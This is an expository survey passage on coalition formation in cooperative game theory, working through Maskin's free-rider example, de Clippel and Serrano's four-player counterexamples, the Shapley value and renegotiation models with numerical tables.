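How much of this is free-riding and how much is the bidding becomes clearer if the free-rider payoff is some number f instead of 9. In the order 1, 2, 3 the bids are 13 − f and 14 − f, so the three players can secure f, f + 1 and f. The grand coalition forms if

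3f + 1 ≤ 24, or f ≤ 7⅔.

Without a procedure, the check requires only that 3f ≤ 24, or f ≤ 8. If f = 7.8, everyone would prefer an equal share of 8 to leaving alone, and every pair would get more than it could earn by itself. The procedure still ends in two coalitions, because the second player can use the competition for the third to ask for 8.8. In that narrow range, the grand coalition fails because of the arrival procedure. At f = 9 it fails with or without that procedure, which makes Maskin's example stronger.

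Both calculations depend on the stay-together expectation. Player 3's demand in the order 1, 2, 3 is safer, because he makes it after players 1 and 2 have signed an agreement they cannot undo, so he is sure of his 9. Player 1 can only predict that players 2 and 3 will sign with each other if he stands aside. This prediction is a good one, because they earn 14 if they sign and nothing if they don't.

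De Clippel and Serrano reach the same conclusion in a model without Maskin's bidding. Players choose their coalitions, and the members of each coalition then share its worth according to a value, so pairs split their earnings evenly. If a player leaves only when he would gain whatever the others do afterwards, the grand coalition is stable, because the others might split up completely. They call that prospect an "incredible threat". If players instead announce their coalitions in turn, the first always stays alone, since the other two will then form a pair and earn 6, 6.5 or 7 each rather than nothing.

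A better reason to doubt the result is that it depends on the kind of contract allowed. Suppose player 1 could offer player 2 an agreement that lapses unless player 3 also joins, like the contracts behind the γ rule of Hart and Kurz. If player 3 refused, players 1 and 2 would not form a coalition and he would get nothing, so he would accept very little to join. Player 1 could then get everyone to join by paying player 2 his 10 and player 3 a token amount, and would keep almost 14.

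However, if player 3 refused, the agreement between players 1 and 2 would lapse, and they could earn 12 by signing another. Player 3 can foresee that they would do this, so he will hold out for 9 again. A conditional contract therefore holds the grand coalition together only if players 1 and 2 can also commit not to sign a new one. Governments whose parliaments ratify a treaty once in a decade might be able to make such a commitment, but it would be hard for three people in a room.

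### The theorems of 2003

The address also contained general results. Maskin proved that his procedure always has an equilibrium of the selected kind, and he described that equilibrium. He then showed that the grand coalition forms when externalities are nonpositive, meaning that no coalition gains when others merge, and that it may fail to form when they are positive. Finally, he showed that without externalities the players' payoffs, averaged over all orders of arrival, equal the Shapley value. De Clippel and Serrano report that the proofs assume three players, and their own four-player examples show that the last two results need further assumptions when there are more than three.

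The Shapley value result is easy to check in the running example by setting the free-rider payoff to zero. In the order 1, 2, 3, player 1 would now bid 13 for player 3 and player 2 would bid 14. Player 2 would win, pay 13 and keep only 1, so player 1 can sign up player 2 for 1. Player 3 gets nothing by staying outside the pair, so he joins for nothing, and player 1 keeps 23.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
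|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

No single row matches the amounts that players add on arrival, listed in the table in the first section, but two rows added together do. Over the two orders where player 3 comes last, player 1 gets a total of 23 and player 2 gets 25. They add the same totals over the two orders where player 3 comes first, with player 1 adding 13 and 10 and player 2 adding 11 and 14.

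De Clippel and Serrano think that this result lends legitimacy to the inefficiency result. The procedure reproduces the best-known value exactly in the simple case, and with three players its outcome is inefficient only when outsiders gain from mergers. If it reproduced no accepted solution in the simple case, critics could easily dismiss it as designed to work against the grand coalition.

A short calculation shows why the sign of the externality matters. Let the players arrive in the order i, j, k. Write bᵢ for what player i gets when the other two have merged, and suppose that player j would win the bidding for player k. Player i can secure bᵢ. Player j can secure v({j,k}) minus player i's highest bid, which is v({i,k}) − bᵢ. Player k can secure bₖ once the others have signed. These amounts add up to

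[ v({j,k}) + bᵢ ] + [ bᵢ + bₖ − v({i,k}) ].

The first bracket is what the players earn in total when i is alone and the others are a pair. By superadditivity, this cannot exceed v(N). The second bracket is the sum of what i and k would each get as outsiders, minus what they earn as a pair. If mergers never help outsiders, an outsider earns no more than it would with everyone apart, while a pair earns at least what its members would earn with everyone apart. The second bracket is then zero or negative, so v(N) is enough to meet all three claims. In Maskin's example the brackets are 14 + 9 = 23 and 9 + 9 − 13 = 5, which add up to the 28 found above.

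Alonso-Meijide and colleagues describe Maskin's superadditivity condition as applying to each merger, as explained earlier, but de Clippel and Serrano say it requires the grand coalition to earn more in total than any other structure. The calculation above uses the merger condition and shows only that everyone joins. Hafalir found that this condition does not ensure that joining is efficient when externalities are negative, so the players could all join and earn less than they did apart.

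### History, observation and theory

Maskin's case against the grand coalition mixes claims of different kinds, and they are not equally well supported.

Maskin points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern devoted three quarters of their book to cooperative theory, and that leading textbooks followed them until the mid-1980s. Three standard texts of the early 1990s then gave it little or no space. In his 2016 chapter he adds that every Nobel prize for game theory so far had gone to noncooperative work. That is hard to reconcile with the 2012 prize, which Lloyd Shapley and Alvin Roth received for stable allocations and market design. Shapley's share rested on matching theory, a branch of cooperative game theory in which people commonly end up in many separate pairs.

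The decline is not in much doubt, but Maskin's explanation for it is a conjecture, and he presents it as one. In 2011 he writes that he believes the three faults were responsible, and in 2016 he introduces the neglect of externalities with "perhaps". The reasons he gives also do not explain why the change came in the 1980s. The characteristic function had ignored externalities since 1944, and Thrall and Lucas had offered a replacement in 1963. He also credits Nash equilibrium with being logically coherent and with predicting well once players have experience, but Nash had published it in 1950.

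Maskin also writes that assuming the grand coalition "flies in the face of reality", since in most settings there are several smaller coalitions. He cites bargaining between unions and management, competition between companies, and trade between nations. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), who work on externalities, similarly complain that the literature deals almost exclusively with dividing the worth of the grand coalition, although in many economic problems that coalition would probably be unstable and never form.

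It is plausible, even without a count, that several coalitions commonly form, but this does not show why they do. Competing companies stay apart partly because antitrust law forbids them to merge, and Aumann and Dreze had already listed other obstacles unrelated to free-riding, such as the cost of running a large organisation. Maskin's examples of bargaining among coalitions also vary in how many of the possible members join. Nearly every country joined the Paris climate agreement, whereas many oil producers remain outside the OPEC cartel.

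The theoretical claims are the strongest part of Maskin's argument, although he was not the first to criticize how cooperative theory treats externalities. Bloch objected in 1996, in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, that most cooperative approaches define the gains from cooperation independently of the coalitions that outsiders form. De Clippel and Serrano point out that Ray and Vohra also published a similar free-rider example four years before Maskin's address.

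Maskin states his conclusion too generally. He writes that there is good reason not to expect the grand coalition in a model with externalities, but his 2003 theorem implies the opposite when there are three players and externalities are nonpositive. When externalities are positive, whether the grand coalition forms depends on their size. If the free-rider payoff in his example were 7 instead of 9, all the players would join whatever order they arrived in, and their average payoffs would again be 7.5, 8 and 8.5. Still, his original example proves that players may have good reason to stay apart when everyone could gain from a single agreement, which is enough to make efficiency a poor axiom for predicting their behavior.

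### The open problem

Maskin ends the 2016 chapter by stating that cooperative theory in its current form does not allow for an outcome with two coalitions. He poses the problem of developing an approach that "properly accommodates the formation of multiple coalitions", and he holds that only a solution would make the theory relevant to economics. He does not list the conditions that a solution would have to meet.

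Some of Maskin's requirements for a theory can be inferred from what he praises and criticises. The theory would have to determine both which coalitions form and what each player gets, and it could not assume efficiency. In his example, it should allow two players to form a coalition while the other free-rides. In 2003 he showed that his procedure yields the Shapley value when there are no externalities, so he presumably wanted a solution to agree with some classical one in that case. The theory should also keep what he considers the main advantages of cooperative theory, which are that it doesn't need a detailed list of strategies and that its predictions change gradually when payoffs do.

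On a literal reading, existing work already met several of these conditions. The models of Bloch, Ray and Vohra, and Montero all allow several coalitions, and in 2013 Ray and Vohra surveyed the bargaining approach at length for the *Handbook of Game Theory*. In Maskin's own example, equilibrium binding agreements even give the answer he wanted, a coalition of two and a free-rider. He discusses none of these models in the chapter, and the only work he cites on games with externalities is Myerson's 1977 article.

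Any explanation of why the bargaining models did not satisfy Maskin is therefore an inference. The most likely reason is that they depend on details he wants cooperative theory to leave out. In the simplified version of his game, for example, whether the grand coalition ever forms depends on who makes the next proposal after a refusal. A theorist who knows only the partition function cannot tell which prediction to use.

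A passage in the 2011 commentary fits this reading, although it is about another subject. Maskin argues there that Nash equilibrium works best in mechanism design, where someone chooses the rules of a game to reach a given goal, so everyone knows the rules. He contrasts this with Ford, Chrysler and General Motors, for whom the timing, the possible moves and the payoffs are all unclear. A model of how these three firms might form coalitions would need a protocol that nobody could specify. He also notes that the Nash Program, the effort to unite cooperative and noncooperative theory that Nash began in 1951, had so far had little effect on applied work.

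Maskin's own procedure has the same weakness. It fixes an order of arrival, makes early agreements unconditional and selects one equilibrium among several. If player 3 moves first, he stays alone in de Clippel and Serrano's game of announcements, but under Maskin's rules he always ends up in a pair. Thirteen years after the address, Maskin still called the problem open, which suggests that he regarded the procedure as an argument against the grand coalition rather than as the missing theory.

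*Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game* (2021) quotes Maskin's 2011 commentary as a reason to model the formation of several coalitions with a noncooperative game instead of cooperative theory. It also cites Myerson's 1991 remark that a model of cooperation should not abandon its foundations in individual decisions. If that is right, Maskin's problem has no solution of the kind he asked for, and the model has to include the details of the bargaining because they affect the outcome.

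Maskin could not fully keep at least one of the advantages he hoped to keep, because a theory that allows different coalition structures must sometimes switch between them, and the players' total earnings then jump unless the theory predicts only probabilities. In Maskin's procedure, with the players in the order 1, 2, 3, this jump occurs when the free-rider payoff rises past 7⅔. Just below that level, player 1 unites everyone and pays player 3 about 7.67, while just above it, player 1 stays out and player 3 joins player 2 for about 5.33.

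## Where Maskin's three-player results fail, 2008

Maskin proved his 2003 theorems only for three players. A fourth player complicates the bargaining because two pairs can face each other, and the players who arrive early compete for two latecomers instead of one. In their comment, de Clippel and Serrano tested two of the theorems on four-player games. They then built their own model to see how much of Maskin's argument holds without his procedure.

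### Two pairs and no externalities

The first game has four players, a, b, c and d. Each earns 0 alone, and no coalition's worth depends on what the players outside it do.

| Pair | Worth | Larger coalition | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b} | 40 | {a,b,c} | 101 |
| {a,c} | 1 | {a,b,d} | 41 |
| {a,d} | 10 | {a,c,d} | 31 |
| {b,c} | 100 | {b,c,d} | 101 |
| {b,d} | 40 | {a,b,c,d} | 120 |
| {c,d} | 30 | | |

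Any two coalitions earn more if they merge. Since there are no externalities, Maskin's theorem implies that all four players join a single coalition, whatever order they arrive in. Suppose they arrive in the order a, b, c, d and follow his rules, under which the winner of each bidding contest pays the loser's bid.

1. Suppose first that a and b are apart and b has signed c. Player d adds 10 to what a earns, but only 1 to the 100 that b and c already earn. So a wins d for 1 and keeps 9.
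2. If a had signed c instead, d would add 30 to {a,c} and 40 to b. Player b would win d, and a would be left with a pair worth 1.
3. Player a therefore prefers to let b have c. Player c joins b for nothing, because if he stayed on his own, b would outbid him for d. This gives b the full 100.
4. Since b can get 100 by refusing a's opening offer, a has to pay him 100 to sign him up.
5. Player a would then need c as well. If c refused to join {a,b}, he could compete for d, who adds 30 to c but only 1 to {a,b}. He would win d for 1 and keep 29, so he demands 29.
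6. Player d would join the other three for nothing. Uniting everyone would thus cost a 129, when the grand coalition earns 120.

So a lets b go and later signs d. The payoffs are (9, 100, 0, 1), a total of 110. The same two pairs form if b arrives before a, because b would have to pay 9 to a and 29 to c to sign both. That would leave him 82, less than the 100 he gets with c alone.

The cause is a side effect of the bidding. When b signs c, he loses most of his interest in d, so a can sign d for 1. The merger of b and c therefore helps a, even though it does not change what any other coalition can earn. This can't happen with three players, because once two have merged, the third has nobody left to sign.

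The game does have divisions that could satisfy everyone, such as (10, 75, 30, 5), which is in the core. But no core division gives b more than 89, since the other three can earn 31 without him. Player b can ask for 100 because c has to answer before d arrives. Players c and d get 1 between them, although they could earn 30 as a pair. De Clippel and Serrano add that slightly changing the numbers would make the externalities strictly negative and leave the outcome inefficient.

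### The Shapley value with four players

The same game contradicts Maskin's theorem about the Shapley value. The Shapley value always divides the full 120, so it cannot be the average of payoffs that add up to only 110 in some orders. De Clippel and Serrano offer a second game to show that the theorem can fail even when everyone joins in every order.

All four players together now earn 10. The coalition {a,b,c} earns 9, {a,b,d} earns 8, {a,c,d} earns 7 and {b,c,d} earns 6. A pair that includes a earns 1, and every other coalition earns nothing. Everyone joins in all 24 orders. The comment gives the players' payoffs, summed over those orders, as (72, 64, 56, 48), but their Shapley values, summed the same way, are (78, 62, 54, 46).

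De Clippel and Serrano attribute the gap to the small pairs. In their calculation, a worth of 1 is too small to influence the bidding, so the payoffs are the same as if those pairs earned nothing. But the Shapley value counts what a player adds to every coalition, including a single partner. Player a therefore receives 6 more in total over the 24 orders, 2 from each of the other players.

But this calculation contains a slip, because the small pairs affect the price even though they never decide who wins. Suppose the order is b, a, c, d and a refuses b's offer. If b signed c, he would still have to win d, and a would bid 1 for d because {a,d} earns 1. Player b would have to pay that 1, which would leave him 5 of the 6 that {b,c,d} earns, so he bids 5 for c. Player a would earn 7 with c and d, so he wins c for 5 and keeps 2, rather than the 1 that the comment gives him.

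In each of the six orders in which a arrives second, the same correction moves 1 from the first player to a. The sums become (78, 62, 54, 46), as the Shapley value requires, so the second game is not a counterexample.

The claim it was meant to support is still true, as a change to the first game shows. Suppose the four players earn 200 together instead of 120, so that the first to arrive can always afford to unite everyone. Summed over the 24 orders of arrival, the payoffs under Maskin's procedure are (702, 1750, 1546, 802), while those under the Shapley value are (702, 1778, 1502, 818). On average, c gets about 1.8 too much, and b and d get too little. With four players, the procedure can therefore depart from the Shapley value even when nobody stays out. This weakens the argument that the procedure can be trusted in harder cases because its result in the simple case is respectable.

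### Choosing whom to bargain with

De Clippel and Serrano wanted to show that Maskin's insight about externalities holds without his particular procedure, so they separated two decisions that the procedure mixes. Players first choose whom to bargain with, which produces a coalition structure. Each coalition then divides its entire worth according to a value, so any loss must come from the first stage. Members cannot ask for more by pointing to deals they could have made with outsiders.

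Shenoy had studied this two-stage process in 1979 for games without externalities. Once the value is fixed, each player knows his payoff in every coalition structure. De Clippel and Serrano use three tests to predict which structure forms:

- **Dominance:** A coalition is strictly dominant if all its members do better in it than in any other coalition, whatever the outsiders do. If such a coalition exists, it forms, and the test then moves on to the players who remain.
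- **The core:** A structure is stable unless some group could leave and make all its members better off, however the others react.
- **Announcements:** The players speak in a fixed order and each names a coalition. It forms only if all its members have named it.

The tests can disagree, but when repeated use of the dominance test places every player in a coalition, the resulting structure is the only one that passes the core test. Players who make announcements also reach it, whatever order they announce in. De Clippel and Serrano therefore regard it as a robust prediction.

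They apply the model to Maskin's game twice, once with the free-rider payoff of 9 and once without it. Each entry lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3.

| Coalition structure | With free-riding | Without free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 7.5, 8, 8.5 | 7.5, 8, 8.5 |
| {2,3} and {1} | 9, 7, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| {1,3} and {2} | 6.5, 9, 6.5 | 6.5, 0, 6.5 |
| {1,2} and {3} | 6, 6, 9 | 6, 6, 0 |
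| All apart | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The grand coalition is strictly dominant without free-riding because everyone does best in it. When free-riding is possible, each player would most like to be alone while the other two form a pair, and no coalition is strictly dominant. Players who make announcements then end up as a pair and a free-rider, as described earlier, and lose part of the 24. The two games differ only in this externality, so it causes the loss.

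The fixed value does make agreement harder. If player 1 stays out, the payoffs are 9, 7 and 7. All three would prefer to share the 24 as 9⅓, 7⅓ and 7⅓, but the value prescribes 7.5, 8 and 8.5. In an earlier version of the analysis, de Clippel and Serrano explain that the reasoning behind the Coase theorem fails here because the players have committed to a sharing rule before choosing their partners. In Maskin's own procedure, players can negotiate payments and still stay apart, so the fixed rule does not fully explain his example.

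### A pair that leaves the third player out

Separate coalitions can also form when no player can free-ride. In Example 4 of the comment, players 1 and 2 earn 16 as a pair, players 1 and 3 earn 14, and players 2 and 3 earn 12. All three together earn 18, and a player alone always earns 0.

The Shapley value of the whole game is (7, 6, 5). Players 1 and 2 would get 8 each as a pair. With player 3, player 1 would get only 7 and player 2 only 6. The pair {1,2} is therefore strictly dominant, and player 3 gets nothing. Under all three tests, the players earn a total of 16 instead of 18.

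This is a precise version of the lunch story that Aumann and Dreze credited to Maschler, in which two players sign quickly before a third can join them. In Maschler's game, all pairs earned the same, so each player was indifferent between his two possible partners and no pair was strictly dominant. When pairs earn different amounts, that indifference disappears, and players 1 and 2 no longer need to meet by chance to form a pair.

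Externalities are thus not the only cause of separate coalitions. A theory that only added them to the characteristic function would not explain why player 3 is alone in this game. The pair stays separate from him because he adds only 2 to its 16 but could claim 5 once he joined the grand coalition.

That claim depends on how the second stage works. Hart and Kurz (1983) also let players form coalitions before sharing, but treated each coalition as a union that enters a larger negotiation as a block. They used the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value in which the members of a union arrive consecutively. If players 1 and 2 form a union in Example 4, the payoffs are 9, 8 and 1. Players 1 and 2 still benefit from joining, but player 3 gets 1 and none of the grand coalition's worth is lost. As de Clippel and Serrano observe, outcomes in such a model are efficient by definition, since the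 players always share the worth of the grand coalition.

Even without externalities, bargaining can be inefficient when there is no fixed rule for sharing. In *Bargaining and Buyout*, Lee (2013) lets players choose their partners strategically and buy out each other's resources and rights for an upfront payment. Lee proves that, under a condition on how patient the players are, no stationary equilibrium is efficient if some coalition smaller than the grand coalition earns a positive amount and some player adds a positive amount to the grand coalition. Both conditions on earnings hold in the running example without externalities, where Maskin's procedure unites everyone. The two results differ because the players bargain under different rules.

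### When everyone joins

De Clippel and Serrano also look for conditions under which players who choose their own partners will all join. Their main result, Proposition 3, applies to a game that one can write as the sum of two others. In one of these, the worth of a coalition depends only on how many members it and the other coalitions have. The other has no externalities. The grand coalition is then strictly dominant, and is the only efficient structure, under these conditions:

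- In the game that depends only on sizes, no coalition in any structure earns more per member than the grand coalition.
- The game without externalities is convex, so players add at least as much to larger coalitions.
- At least one of these two conditions holds strictly throughout.

If the free-rider's payoff in Maskin's example is f instead of 9, the payoffs can be split into two parts. The first depends only on coalition sizes and gives 12 to each pair, 21 to the grand coalition and f to the free-rider. The second gives 0, 1 and 2 to the pairs and 3 to the grand coalition, and is convex. In the first part, the grand coalition earns 7 per member and a pair earns 6 per member, so the proposition applies whenever f is below 7.

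The proposition's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The lowest payoff in the grand coalition is player 1's 7.5, so the grand coalition is strictly dominant for every f below 7.5. In Maskin's procedure, it forms for f up to 7⅓ if players 1 and 3 arrive before player 2, and up to 7⅔ in the other orders. All these limits are well below 9, so his example does not depend on a close choice between models.

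Proposition 4 covers games that cannot be split in this way, where different values may give different payoffs. It uses de Clippel and Serrano's payoff ranges for values under which a player's payoff never falls when his contributions rise. If the least each player could get in the grand coalition exceeds the most he could get in any other coalition, everyone joins under all these values. In the game where only player 1 can free-ride, this would require the grand coalition to earn more than 28.5 instead of 24, or players 2 and 3 to earn less than 9.5 as a pair instead of 14.

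Even in this model, negative externalities alone do not guarantee that the grand coalition forms. De Clippel and Serrano give an example in which four players earn 1 together, and player 2 loses 10 if he is alone while players 3 and 4 are in the same coalition. If players 3 and 4 form a pair, players 1 and 2 earn nothing as a pair, but player 2 avoids the loss of 10 by joining player 1. Under the externality-free value, they share that benefit equally, so player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −5. Player 1 therefore gets more than the total of 1 that the grand coalition could divide among all four players. If the players speak in the order 1, 3, 4, 2, they end up in these two pairs.

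Without externalities, the proposition reduces to the case of convex games. *Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games* (2007) contains a closely related result, that under the Shapley value no player in a convex game prefers a smaller coalition. Another solution, the τ-value, has this property for up to three players but not for more. The paper also shows that every solution with the property selects a division in the core, though some solutions that do so lack the property.

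Suppose one player earns 1, two earn 4 together and three earn 9. Each player gets 1 alone, 2 in a pair and 3 in the grand coalition, so everyone wants to join, though not necessarily first. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, considers players who have committed to joining eventually and are paid what they add when they arrive. The first to arrive gets 1, the second 3 and the third 5, so a player who could go first would rather let someone else do so. Lim proves that in convex games this problem arises unless a player adds the same amount to every coalition.

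Spreading out the payments solves this. In the example, the second arrival could take 2 of the 3 he adds and pass 1 to the first. The third could take 3 of his 5 and pass 1 to each of the others. Each player then ends up with 3 regardless of when he joins, so nobody gains by waiting. Lim shows that a suitable schedule exists for every efficient division if payments may be negative. The total and its final division stay the same, and players' willingness to go first depends only on when the payments are made.

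### How much depends on the rules

All results of this kind depend on the assumed process, so de Clippel and Serrano propose judging them by their robustness and the appeal of the process. Their own model does well on robustness, because the effect of free-riding in Maskin's game does not depend on a particular bidding contest or on which value is chosen from a large class. Its weakness is that it assumes commitment to a known sharing rule, which suits partners in a law firm better than governments that negotiate shares and membership together.

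The bidding game of Ju and Wettstein illustrates this dependence, because it unites all three players in Maskin's example. After a refusal the proposer waits outside, so a player cannot become a free-rider by refusing. If player 1 proposes and is turned down, he can later pay the pair {2,3} its 14 and keep 10 of the 24. This makes it attractive to be the proposer, but the players bid for the role in advance. To win it, player 1 pays 1 to player 2 and 1.5 to player 3. He then offers them 7 each and is left with 7.5, his Shapley payoff in the game without free-riding, so the bidding has removed the advantage of being outside. These rules would be hard to impose on countries negotiating a pollution treaty, since any of them can refuse to take part and still enjoy the cleaner air.

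## Whether renegotiation brings everyone together in the end, 1998 to 2026

A country that stays out of a pollution treaty this year can still join it next year. Maskin's procedure does not allow this, because bargaining stops once the last player has answered. One objection to the procedure, based on the reasoning behind the Coase theorem, is that if separate coalitions leave money unclaimed, they can sign a further agreement and share it.

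### The last 1 of the 24

When Maskin's players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, players 2 and 3 form a pair and the payoffs are 9, 10 and 4. His analysis ends there, but the pair and player 1 could then sign a second agreement, which would form the grand coalition and raise the total from 23 to 24. If they split the extra 1 equally, everyone would gain, and the payoffs would be 9⅓, 10⅓ and 4⅓.

The reply in Ray and Vohra's 1999 footnote, that someone else may then take the outsider's place, also applies here. Once player 1 has joined, player 3 is left with 4⅓ and has the most to gain from staying out.

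Players who foresee the second agreement also have more reason to hold out. Suppose players 1 and 2 have signed and player 3 has not. The pair earns 12 and player 3 gets 9, and a later agreement among all three would raise the total from 21 to 24. If player 3 can expect half of that gain, staying outside is worth 10.5 to him, so he will ask for that much instead of 9 to join at once. Renegotiation can recover the lost money, but it also raises the reward for being the outsider. Players may compete for that position or wait for the others to sign first.

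Much then depends on who can undo an agreement. If any change needs the consent of all three, player 3 cannot leave the deal that gives him 4⅓, but if he is allowed to leave while the other two carry on, he will.

### When every signatory must consent

In a game without externalities, renegotiation leads to an efficient outcome, as in the Coase theorem. In Maschler's lunch game, any pair earns 8 and all three players together earn 9. Suppose players 1 and 2 first sign an agreement for their 8, which neither can drop without the other's consent. They can then admit player 3 for part of the remaining 1 without risking their 8. Ray and Vohra use a game of the same form to explain why coalitions may grow step by step.

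In *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation*, Seidmann and Winter (1998) studied games without externalities, with any number of players. They proved that the grand coalition always forms if coalitions can renegotiate their agreements and players continue to bargain after carrying them out. If players who carry out an agreement must stop bargaining, the final coalitions may be smaller. They also found that, under either rule, the grand coalition cannot form in one step when the core is empty, as it is in Maschler's game.

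Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, let players collect payoffs while they negotiate. An agreement lasts for ever unless all its signatories consent to change it. Without externalities, the process always settles down, for any number of players and even if they react to the whole history of the talks. The final outcome is efficient if players choose what benefits others when their own payoffs are unaffected. Ray and Vohra use a four-player example to show why this condition matters. Players 1 and 2 earn 1 together, players 3 and 4 earn 1 together, and all four earn 3. The two pairs can remain separate if whoever rejects a proposal then demands the entire extra 1, so that every proposal fails.

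When there are externalities, whether renegotiation can reach an efficient outcome depends on the number of players. With three patient players, Hyndman and Ray prove that there is always some starting point from which an equilibrium leads to an efficient outcome. With four, they construct a game in which every stationary equilibrium is inefficient from every starting point.

Even with three players, the wrong starting point can trap them. Ray and Vohra call the following example the failed partnership:

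| Coalition structure | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apart | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {1,2} and {3} | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| {1,3} and {2} | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| {2,3} and {1} | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 are partners. All three players would earn more if the partnership ended, but player 1 refuses to end it because he knows that players 2 and 3 would then sign with each other and leave him with nothing. He would agree if players 2 and 3 could promise never to sign with each other, or if they paid him slightly more than the 5 per period he gives up.

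Such payments can also do harm. Suppose three players earn 6 each when apart, 5 each as partners, and 0 when the other two are partners. Every partnership lowers everyone's payoff, but Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2005 that two players may form one anyway so that the outsider will pay them to dissolve it. Once the outsider has paid, two players can do the same again. Ray and Vohra describe these payments as ransom. If coalitions could not pay one another up front, the players would stay apart.

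In both examples, the grand coalition earns less than the players could earn apart. But in Maskin's game it earns more than any other structure, so it could give every player at least what he gets elsewhere. Hyndman and Ray prove that when the grand coalition can do this, every stationary equilibrium eventually becomes efficient, for any number of players, if coalitions make no upfront payments to each other. Only the grand coalition earns 24 in Maskin's game, so everyone ends up in it when agreements change only with their signatories' consent.

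Gomes (2005), in *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, reached a similar conclusion for any number of players who write and renegotiate contracts. Coalitions in this model can grow but never shrink. If the grand coalition is efficient, it forms after a finite number of rounds, and the loss before it forms vanishes as players become more patient. If it is inefficient, agreement takes longer when externalities are positive, and some loss may remain even when bargaining is almost frictionless.

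### When players can leave on their own

Hideo Konishi and Debraj Ray took a more general approach in *Coalition Formation as a Dynamic Process* (2003). In each period, a group with the power to change the coalition structure may do so, but only if its members expect to gain in the long run. Their expectations must match what the players actually do. The coalition structure may never settle under this process. There can be any number of players, and the game determines whose consent a change needs.

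Ray and Vohra show this with three players whose agreements last one period. Each player gets 12 when all three cooperate and 6 when each acts alone. If one player leaves, he gets 16 and the remaining partners get 7 each. The partners then break up so that all three can start again. A player who leaves therefore gains 4 in the first period and loses 6 in the next. If a payoff one period later is worth δ times as much, a player stays when δ exceeds ⅔.

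If the outsider gets 19 instead of 16, he gains 7 immediately by leaving and still loses only 6 in the next period. Someone then always leaves, however patient the players are. The players go from full cooperation to a pair and an outsider, then to complete separation, and then back to full cooperation. Each player averages 9⅔ over the cycle instead of 12.

Maskin's game can have a better outcome under such rules. Suppose every pair earns 13 and partners share equally, and everyone expects a pair to break up and all three to reunite. A player who leaves the grand coalition gets 9, then 0, and then 8 again, instead of 8 throughout, so he stays unless δ is below ⅛. A partner who breaks up the remaining pair gives up 6.5 now to get 8 one period sooner, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 13/16. The manoeuvre Chander described can therefore hold the grand coalition together even when players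 count what they earn along the way, provided they are patient.

The problem changes again when players can leave for good. In *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options*, Bloch and Gomes (2004) let any number of players form coalitions by buying control of one another's resources. Every seller must consent to a purchase, but after each round of offers any player can take a permanent action alone and leave the talks.

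The outcome depends on whether the others can affect what a player gets after he has left. If they cannot, a patient player loses almost nothing by waiting one more round. His outside option will still be there, and he may get the chance to propose the grand coalition and keep part of what it adds. In the version published in 2006, Bloch and Gomes prove that patient players then reach an efficient outcome in every stationary equilibrium, as long as they do not all leave only because they expect each other to.

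If the others can affect the outside option, every equilibrium may be inefficient. Bloch and Gomes construct a three-player game in which two players gain a large advantage by joining forces. The pair and the remaining player then each hope to be the only one to leave, and with some probability somebody leaves before they sign a joint agreement. Maskin's game lacks the protection of a fixed outside option, because an outsider's payoff depends on the other two. Agreement can still succeed. In another of Bloch and Gomes's applications, three countries reduce pollution for their common benefit, and the grand coalition forms either at once or in two steps.

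### Agreements built on earlier agreements

In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) asks separately whether the grand coalition ever forms and whether it lasts. The model uses Konishi and Ray's framework but lets coalitions sign agreements as units, so a pair can join a wider agreement without giving up its own. Heitzig had already studied such nested agreements in *Efficiency in face of externalities when binding hierarchical agreements are possible* (2011). In 2018 Heitzig and Ulrike Kornek applied the idea to countries that link their carbon markets, and concluded that a global market would emerge "but probably not in one move".

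A new agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers. Its signatories divide the difference between their joint payoff with the agreement and what it would be if only that agreement were missing, and each gets a positive share. Players can make side payments of any size. Because the grand coalition earns more than any other structure, an agreement among all the existing coalitions raises every player's current payoff.

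Heitzig does not use Maskin's numbers, but they fit the model. With equal shares, the players end up with different payoffs depending on who signed first:

| First agreement | Payoffs of 1, 2, 3 before all sign | Added when all sign | Final payoffs of 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 24 | 8, 8, 8 |
| {1,2} | 6, 6, 9 | 3 | 7, 7, 10 |
| {1,3} | 6.5, 9, 6.5 | 2 | 7⅙, 9⅔, 7⅙ |
| {2,3} | 9, 7, 7 | 1 | 9⅓, 7⅓, 7⅓ |

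Each player would like the other two to sign first. The outsider keeps his advantage in the final agreement because the signatories measure its benefits against what he was already getting. But if players 2 and 3 are patient, they may prefer to cancel their two-player agreement and start again, since an agreement among all three would give them 8 each. Heitzig finds the same incentive in a three-player example with a public good.

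The model has no fixed order of proposals. Players make a change only if everyone who must consent expects to do at least as well from it as from further negotiation. They also reject a change if every member of some group prefers another change that the group can make without anyone else's consent. Every acceptable change that is some player's favourite has a chance of happening. Heitzig constructs a bargaining game with proposals, amendments and a final vote, whose equilibria follow these rules when a failed round leaves players almost no worse off.

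### Why the grand coalition lasts

Heitzig proves that a grand coalition, once reached, lasts forever, however many players there are and however patient they are. The proof depends on who may cancel an agreement.

Suppose first that cancelling needs everyone's consent. The players would then cancel only if each of them expected more from breaking up than from staying. But their total can never exceed what the grand coalition earns, so they cannot all gain.

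Now suppose that any one signatory can cancel an agreement. If players 2 and 3 signed first and player 1 joined them later, player 1 can cancel only the wider agreement, which returns everyone to the position they had just chosen to leave. Player 2 can also cancel his agreement with player 3, and the wider agreement then lapses too, because the pair that signed it no longer exists. But he could have cancelled his agreement with player 3 before signing the wider one, and if he preferred that, he would not have signed.

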